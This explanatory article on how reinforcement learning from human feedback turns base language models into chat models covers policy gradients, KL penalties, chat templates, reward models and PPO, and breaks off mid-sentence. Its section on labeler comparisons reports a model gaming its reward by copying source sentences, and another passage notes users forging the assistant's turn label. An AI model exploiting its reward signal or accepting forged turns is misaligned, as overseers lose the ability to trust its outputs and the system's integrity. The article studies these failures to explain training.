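# How scored completions become a training objective: turning base models into chat models

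## From text predictor to scored completions

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which only continues text. During post-training, which usually takes much less computation, they turn the base model into a chat model, which replies to a person turn by turn.

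In much of post-training, the model generates completions to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm combines the scores into a loss, the number that training reduces by changing the model's parameters. Over the years, developers have scored answers on more criteria, including whether people prefer them, whether they are harmless, whether a program can confirm them, and whether they meet a written rubric. Developers have also changed how they combine the scores, and both choices affect the finished model.

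### Why a question may get more questions

A base model continues a question with whatever tends to follow such text, because nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer. The continuation might be an answer (as on a help page), another question (as on a worksheet), or a list of options (as in a quiz). The model assigns some probability to each, and the user sees whichever one is randomly sampled.

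GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, behaved this way. In an example from Fortune (2022), a user who asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old may get back a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then one about the big bang. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes real outputs. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its variables, it wrote four lettered options and stopped. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they reported that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem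 to the training task, because predicting the next word of internet text is different from doing what the user wants.

Larger base models still ramble. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models produce the fact but differ in the text around it.

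Base models differ in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on 500 competition-style mathematics questions, using GPT-4o-mini to classify each output as an answer or a continuation. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time with no special formatting. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a chat template (fixed text that marks who is speaking). The researchers guess that Qwen2.5's makers included question-and-answer pairs in its pretraining data. If so, "base model" is a matter of degree, and a developer who starts from Qwen2.5 is already partway to a chat model.

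### The loop

A base model already contains everything needed to define a chat model in one sense: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible completion $y$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this probability as a product over tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written before step $t$. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system on rewards for its own actions, has a word for such a distribution over actions: a policy. Post-training moves the policy's probability from bad completions to good ones. The scored version of the process runs as follows.

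1. Take a prompt from a training set.
2. Sample one or more completions from the policy.
3. Have a grader score each completion. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts human judgements.
4. Combine each completion's scores into a single number, its reward $r(x, y)$.
5. Adjust the parameters so that high-reward completions become more likely and low-reward ones less likely, then go back to the first step.

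Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They used 31,000 customer prompts. During this stage, a reward model gave each completion one number, and no person wrote or judged anything.

Before it, however, came a simpler kind of update. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write or select good answers and the model trains to reproduce them token by token, with the loss

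$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining loss to better text. Contractors wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT, whose SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and each completion gets a reward that can mark it as bad, which SFT has no direct way to do. Zhao and colleagues write that outside text can expose a model to behaviour it would not reliably produce on its own, while its own samples let training correct what it actually does.

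Both updates took little compute in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. A comparison with prompting partly supports this. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples of following instructions. Getting GPT-3 into the right format therefore closed some of the gap, but most of it remained. The argument from low compute has also weakened since. The RLHF Book puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, at about 5% of total compute and predicts that the share will keep growing.

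### The policy gradient

*Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching notes from Calvin University, lists four completions a model might give to "What is the capital of France?": a multiple-choice quiz, more questions about capitals, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", and the word "Paris" alone. To illustrate the update, suppose these are the only possible completions, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, and a grader gives them rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0.5.

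The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which here starts at 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With four completions one could differentiate the sum directly. With real text the sum has more terms than any computer could visit, so the gradient has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard trick. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the sum turns back into an average over samples:

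$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The policy gradient method samples a completion, finds the change in parameters that would make that completion more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the completion's reward. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from a human opinion or a pass/fail test.

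The formula is correct on average and very noisy on any one sample. Add 10 to all four rewards in the France example. The ranking has not changed, but a sampled quiz now carries a weight of 10, and the update pushes the quiz up almost as hard as it would push the right answer. Over enough samples these pushes cancel, because raising one completion's probability has to lower the others'. Waiting for the cancellation wastes samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward:

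$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled completion. Shen and colleagues give the reason in one line: $\sum_y \pi \nabla \log \pi = \sum_y \nabla \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$, since probabilities add up to one. A natural baseline is the average reward for the prompt. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, is then how much better a completion did than average. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, limits the size of each update and trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO, a later method, uses the average reward of several completions to the same prompt as the baseline.

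With a baseline of 0.2, the France completions have advantages of −0.2, −0.2, +0.8 and +0.3. The quiz earned nothing, so it would have caused no update under the raw rewards, but now its update lowers its probability. The update for "Paris" raises its probability. In this four-way choice, SFT on the full sentence would instead raise that sentence's probability and lower all the others, including that of "Paris", because the training data don't indicate that "Paris" was half right.

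The log of a product is a sum, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ splits into one term per token. When a completion gets a single reward at the end, every token in it receives the same weight, so "The" and "of" get as much credit as "Paris".

### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

Pure reward maximisation would put all the probability on the full sentence. Most training on human preferences adds a cost for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

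$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own completions, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. In practice, developers subtract $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward and run the policy gradient on the result.

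Rafailov and colleagues offer two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty when a rule-based program does the grading, because a program that compares answers does not become less accurate as the policy drifts. This answers the concern about accuracy but not the one about variety. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing that the reference model takes up.

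The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, collect the terms under a single logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

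$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each completion's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here is the France example with the base model as reference and $\beta$ = 0.25.

| Completion | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Best policy |
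|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 5% |
| More questions | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 4% |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 0.10 | 1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 71% |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 19% |

The probability of the full sentence rises from 10% to about 71%, while that of "Paris" ends almost where it began. "Paris" had a positive advantage at the start, but as the full sentence becomes more likely, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.81, above the 0.5 that "Paris" receives. Putting all the probability on the full sentence would give the maximum reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.58, for a net reward of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the policy in the table.

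In this formula, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, just as a baseline is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Doubling the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At $\beta$ = 1 the good answer reaches only 21%, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 it reaches 99%. The grader's scoring scale therefore affects training, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

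The formula also multiplies each completion's existing probability, so a completion with probability zero stays at zero. With $\beta$ = 0.25, a completion that starts at one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, rises to about 55 in a million. Sampling imposes a stricter limit, because a completion that is never sampled contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Liu and colleagues test whether a base model is ready for reinforcement learning by checking that it can sample at least one correct solution, since without one there is no reward signal. All the models they tested passed on mathematics questions. If a model would fail, SFT can first make the missing behaviour likely enough to be sampled.

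In practice, training only approximates $\pi^*$. The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network shares its parameters across all prompts, and computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible text.

### Four places to aggregate

The word "reward" covers several steps of adding or averaging: over criteria, over the tokens of a completion, over the completions to one prompt, and over prompts. How to aggregate at each step is a choice, and some choices that look like bookkeeping affect training.

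Combining the same criterion scores in different ways can change the best policy. The France rewards could come from two scores, one for a correct answer and one for answering in a full sentence, each worth 0 or 1. Averaging them gives the full sentence 1 and "Paris" 0.5, as above. Multiplying them gives "Paris" 0, and the best policy then assigns it a probability of 3% instead of 19%, with the full sentence at 86%.

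A completion's loss is also a sum or average of per-token losses. The 2025 version of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through a five-token completion with an average loss of 2.8 and a ten-token one with an average of 1.9. Averaging within each completion and then across the two gives 2.35, while averaging over all fifteen tokens gives 2.2. The results differ because the first method gives each token of the short completion twice the weight of a token in the long one. *ARLArena* (2026) states the general rule that this method weights each token in proportion to one over its completion's length. Liu and colleagues attribute an unwanted effect to this weighting, which favours short answers among correct ones but tilts the model toward long answers among wrong ones, because each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer is pushed down a tenth as much as each token of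 a 100-token one. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although the published formula doesn't include it.

The algorithm combines the rewards of completions to the same prompt when it computes the baseline. Some methods also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass/fail rewards and eight completions, that division multiplies the update by 2 if four are correct and by about 3 if only one is, so questions that are very hard or very easy for the model get extra weight. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Best-of-n is a much simpler way to use several completions. It samples n of them and keeps the one with the highest score.

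The last choice is how to weight the prompts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared losses that give equal weight to every completion, every prompt or every token. Equal weight per prompt reached the highest performance in the long run, and the researchers adopted it for their recipe. The mix of prompts is an older form of weighting. Ouyang and colleagues capped each user at 200 prompts so that no single customer could dominate InstructGPT's training. Even so, requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, compared with 2.6% for questions about a supplied passage.

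## Turn-taking: answering once and stopping (2019–2022)

A language model receives a whole conversation as one string of tokens. To work as a chat model, it has to treat part of that string as the user's words, write only its own part, and stop once it has answered. Base models do this unreliably. In *Let's Go Through Post-Training Step-By-Step*, Hersch (2026) prompted the small base model Qwen2.5-0.5B with two example questions and answers, followed by "Who are you?" The output first described a system that helps people understand things. It continued with more questions, including "Who are you?" again, answered that with a made-up company, and repeated one sentence about the company over and over. When Hersch asked how to make ratatouille, the output began with a plea for help in the user's voice, then switched to "Certainly!" and started a recipe.

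"Certainly!" is typical of chat assistants, and recent base models may have seen chat transcripts in pretraining. Liu and colleagues' guess that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on question-and-answer pairs fits this explanation. But Hersch's software also wrapped each prompt in a chat template with a hidden instruction to be a helpful assistant, which alone could explain the tone.

The vocabulary contains a special token for the end of a text, which the model predicts like any other token, and generation stops when the model samples it. If a model gives that token probability $q$ at the end of each sentence, it will add $(1-q)/q$ more sentences on average after it has finished answering, which is one sentence at $q = 0.5$ and 19 at $q = 0.05$. A base model learned its $q$ from whole documents, which seldom end after a one-sentence answer.

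### Dialogue prompts and stop sequences

The remedy that takes the least work is to leave the model alone and change the document it is continuing. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, before every user's message. The text is on GitHub, where the user jareddk posted it as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Its opening describes the conversations as a series of dialogues between various people and a polite, honest AI assistant. They cover topics such as salt in pasta water, a physics abstract and nested dictionaries in Python. A label marks each speaker, and a row of dashes separates one conversation from the next.

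A base model that continues this document follows its pattern, writing the assistant's reply and then the label for the human's next turn. Anthropic used that label, "Human:", as a stop sequence, so when the model produced it, the reply ended and the person could type. Askell and colleagues excluded unprompted models from their human comparisons because those models would probably not keep to the format or produce the label.

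The prompt had costs. It filled more than half of the models' 8,192-token window, and the models had to process it again for each conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore tried to train its effect into the weights, a method they called context distillation. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for ordinary text and $p_0$ for the original model, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

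so the new model learns to predict without the prompt what the old one predicted with it. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt does something else. If $C$ is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just read it expects 64, while a model fine-tuned on it expects more lists like it. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time.

Plain-text labels also cause two problems that distillation doesn't fix. An answer that legitimately contains the label, such as a script for a play, ends too early, and a user can type the assistant's label to make their own text look like the assistant's.

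### Templates and end-of-turn tokens

Developers replaced typed labels with reserved tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens mean. Lambert describes the usual arrangement in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training. A developer stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role "system" (for background instructions), "user" or "assistant". A piece of code called the chat template turns the list into one sequence and adds a marker at the start of each turn, and many templates add another at the end. When a person sends a message, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces an end token. On the next turn, the software sends the model the whole history again.

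Hersch found that before any SFT on the template, Qwen2.5-0.5B nearly always began its output with something like "You are a helpful assistant", which came from the hidden system message.

Templates differ in how they mark the end of a turn. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-text token might carry other meanings from pretraining. The Tülu models end their answers with an end-of-text token instead. Harmony, the format OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models, uses different markers for handing over to a tool and returning to the user, and has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. According to Lambert, even a small mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training.

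### Masking the user's words

Ordinary SFT on a templated conversation would also train the model to write the user's questions. To avoid that, developers usually mask the user's tokens out of the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is now the whole conversation and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the assistant should write and 0 for the rest. The model still reads the masked tokens as context. Here is how masking applies to the France question from the previous section.

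| Piece of the sequence | Source when the model is in use | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Template | No |
| "What is the capital of France?" | User | No |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | Template | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Template | No |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Model | Yes |
| Marker that closes the assistant's turn | Model | Yes |

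The last row teaches the model to stop, and it is easy to lose. Training code processes several texts at once, so it pads the shorter ones to equal length with filler tokens, which it masks. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn against the common practice of using the end token as filler. The code then masks the real end token too, and the trained model often keeps writing past the end of its answer. Using a separate padding token fixes this.

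Lambert writes that a model can be trained on every assistant message in a conversation with several turns, or only on the last one. Training on every message gets more examples from each conversation, but it also teaches the model to copy any weak early replies.

### A fixed score for not stopping

Reinforcement learning provides no example answer to copy, so the model has to learn how to end its answer from the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the reward this way before chat models existed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive. The model always wrote 24 tokens, which could easily end mid-sentence. To make the raters' job easier, the researchers showed them only samples with a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each sample at that period.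 During training, any continuation without such a period received a reward of −1, however good the rest was. For summaries, the rule required a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

The researchers called the period a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence. The penalty of −1 was fairly mild, because they had scaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's samples, so −1 was only one standard deviation below average.

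Huang and colleagues describe a version based on the end token. They were reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, and they noticed that the original model's summaries always ended with an end token in fewer than 48 tokens. They suspect that OpenAI used the following procedure:

1. Sample a fixed number of tokens, continuing even if an end token appears.
2. Discard everything after the first end token.
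3. Score what remains with the reward model.
4. If there was no end token, replace the score with −1.

The rule discourages rambling and also avoids a technical problem. Their reward model learned to score a response only at the end token. It still outputs a number at every other token, but training never gave those numbers a meaning. Without step 4, the policy would learn from noise whenever it failed to stop.

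A score of −1 penalizes an unfinished summary only if finished summaries score higher. In one example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model gave the SFT model's finished summary −3.4 and the human-written summary −1.7. If all of a policy's finished summaries scored that low, it would get a higher reward by never stopping. That did not happen here. The PPO model's summary of the same post scored 2.9, and the final models learned to end their summaries. But a developer who copies the −1 without checking the scale of the reward model could end up rewarding a model for not stopping.

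In the same example, the base model, with no further training, repeated the post's title, began an answer, and then kept telling the writer in slightly different words about being in the wrong relationship until it hit the length limit. It scored −6.7. SFT doesn't always fix this. After Hersch fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 52,000 instructions, the model's explanation of machine learning for a ten-year-old still repeated itself for several paragraphs. That is one very small model, but it shows that a model trained on end tokens may still not stop promptly. Poor end-token handling can also add to the separate tendency of preference-trained models to write longer answers. Developers later used small rewards for form in a similar way to get models to put their reasoning inside tags.

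### Does this stage teach only form?

If a prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant, fine-tuning may add little beyond format. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

They tested it by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers. On 300 test prompts, raters judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

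LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, none with more than one exchange. It could still hold a conversation, but in six of ten test chats it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. When the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught the model how to follow a conversation from scratch.

URIAL, also from 2023, went further and did not change the weights at all. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a carefully designed prompt, containing an explanation of the task and some examples, that gets a base model to follow instructions. It is similar in approach to Anthropic's 2021 prompt.

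These results show that a little data or a good prompt can achieve a lot, but they don't show that more training adds nothing. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) make this objection to both LIMA and URIAL in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. LIMA's own results are consistent with this objection. The 43% includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 on the other 57% of prompts. LIMA gave a safe response to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

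Other critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well past a few examples. Developers have responded by using much larger training sets. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens. Lambert puts the SFT set for Tülu 3 at about 300 million tokens and the reasoning set for Olmo 3, a year later, at about 20 billion.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Chen and colleagues count as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its final linear layer, and by that test grade-school mathematics needs more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to stop at the final layer. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model, defining the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as

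$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that performance with access to the weights. The program can contain a prompt, training data or new parameters, so this puts LIMA and URIAL on the same scale. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once you have a pretrained model.

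For some tasks the programs are very short. The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is far too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised its score to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that.

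This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but it doesn't show that post-training teaches only form. The researchers got at most 58.4% from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to do it. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs larger than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers' search missed a better program for the pretrained model. Post-training had also included the training data for this test. Even so, format alone seems unlikely to explain a 24-point gain.

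## One score learned from human comparisons (2019–2022)

A fixed penalty can teach a model to finish a summary, but it doesn't measure the summary's quality. Researchers had long used formulas for that. The standard one, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with people's judgments. Given two summaries from models trained only on examples, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from a better model, the figure fell to about 50%, the same as chance.

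People can judge quality directly, but numerical ratings work badly. Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Good labelers roughly agreed on the order of samples but used the scale differently. When ratings bunched at values like 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output. Choosing the better of two texts requires no scale, and in tests on synthetic tasks such choices were almost as useful as ratings.

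The idea of training on choices came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Most people can recognize a backflip, but few could write an equation for one. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

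### From choices to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each completion, so the choices have to become numbers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every completion has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring one completion to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

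A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

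where $y_w$ is the completion the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters.

Suppose the first of two completions currently scores 1 point higher. If a labeler chooses it, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient widens the gap with magnitude 0.27. If the labeler chooses the second, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient narrows the gap with magnitude 0.73. These gradients cancel out on average when 73% of labelers choose the first completion. The gap therefore settles at the log odds of the labelers' choices, which reflect how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. An answer that everyone finds slightly better gets a larger lead than one that three-quarters of people find far better.

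The formula also makes little allowance for careless mistakes. As the gap between two scores grows, the predicted chance that someone chooses the worse answer approaches zero, but a distracted person makes mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. The losses in the later papers on summaries and InstructGPT don't include this assumption.

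### What labelers compared

OpenAI applied this method to language models in three projects. The first two covered a few specific writing tasks, and the third covered whatever customers asked for.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a story in a given style; summarize | Summarize Reddit posts | Follow customers' instructions |
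| Labeler's job | Pick the best of four | Pick the better of two | Rank four to nine |
| Data | 5,000 choices per style; 60,000 per summary dataset | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Labelers | Scale AI workers | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
| Top priority | Happy or vivid text; useful, accurate summaries | Capturing the essence of the post | Helpfulness |

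Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose one of four texts and used the loss $-\log\big(e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}\big)$, where $r_i$ is the score of text $i$ and $b$ is the chosen text. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The method worked well for style. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time when the target was happiness and 86% when it was vivid description.

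Summaries went less well. OpenAI told labelers to penalize information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts, which the researchers took as a warning. They suspected that some labelers were looking for copied text to judge accuracy quickly. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained with SFT.

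A bug showed more crudely how labeling instructions end up in the score. OpenAI had told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. One night, a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-scoring text while keeping it fluent. By morning, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

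Stiennon and colleagues responded to the labeling problems by supervising labelers more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the lowest-performing workers. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The summaries came from many sources, including human writers, SFT models, earlier reinforcement-learning policies and best-of-n sampling.

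The result was much better than in 2019. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Length accounts for some of the improvement, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

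### Turning rankings into pairs

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues saved labelers' time by having them rank several answers after reading a prompt once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each answer appeared in $K-1$ pairs, so the model kept training on the same text. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example:

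$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a nine-answer prompt from counting six times as much as a four-answer one. The reward model also processes each answer once instead of once per pair, which saves computation. The researchers dropped ties.

Labelers also gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts or harmful advice, but the loss used only their ranking of the answers. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, labelers put helpfulness first in the training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it partly judged InstructGPT by a standard it had not trained the model to meet.

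### PPO and the pretraining term

OpenAI then used PPO to train the policy on the learned score. For InstructGPT, each round of the loop from the first section used 512 completions. PPO also trains a second network, the value network, which estimated at each token how much reward was still to come. The token's advantage $A_t$ came from comparing these estimates with what actually followed. The training code then split the batch into eight parts and updated the policy on each.

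The value network started as a copy of the reward model. The reward model scores only the whole completion, but the value network makes an estimate at each token, so it can give some tokens more credit than others.

By the later updates in a round, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the completions. PPO limits how far it can profit from moving away. With $\rho_t$ for the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled, PPO maximizes

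$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Within a round, it therefore doesn't improve the training objective to make a good token more than 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it, or a bad token more than 20% less likely. Training ran for 256,000 completions, about eight for each prompt.

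The first models trained this way got worse at some things GPT-3 could do. Their scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they worried that it would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. To reduce it, they continued training on ordinary pretraining text alongside PPO. The full objective is

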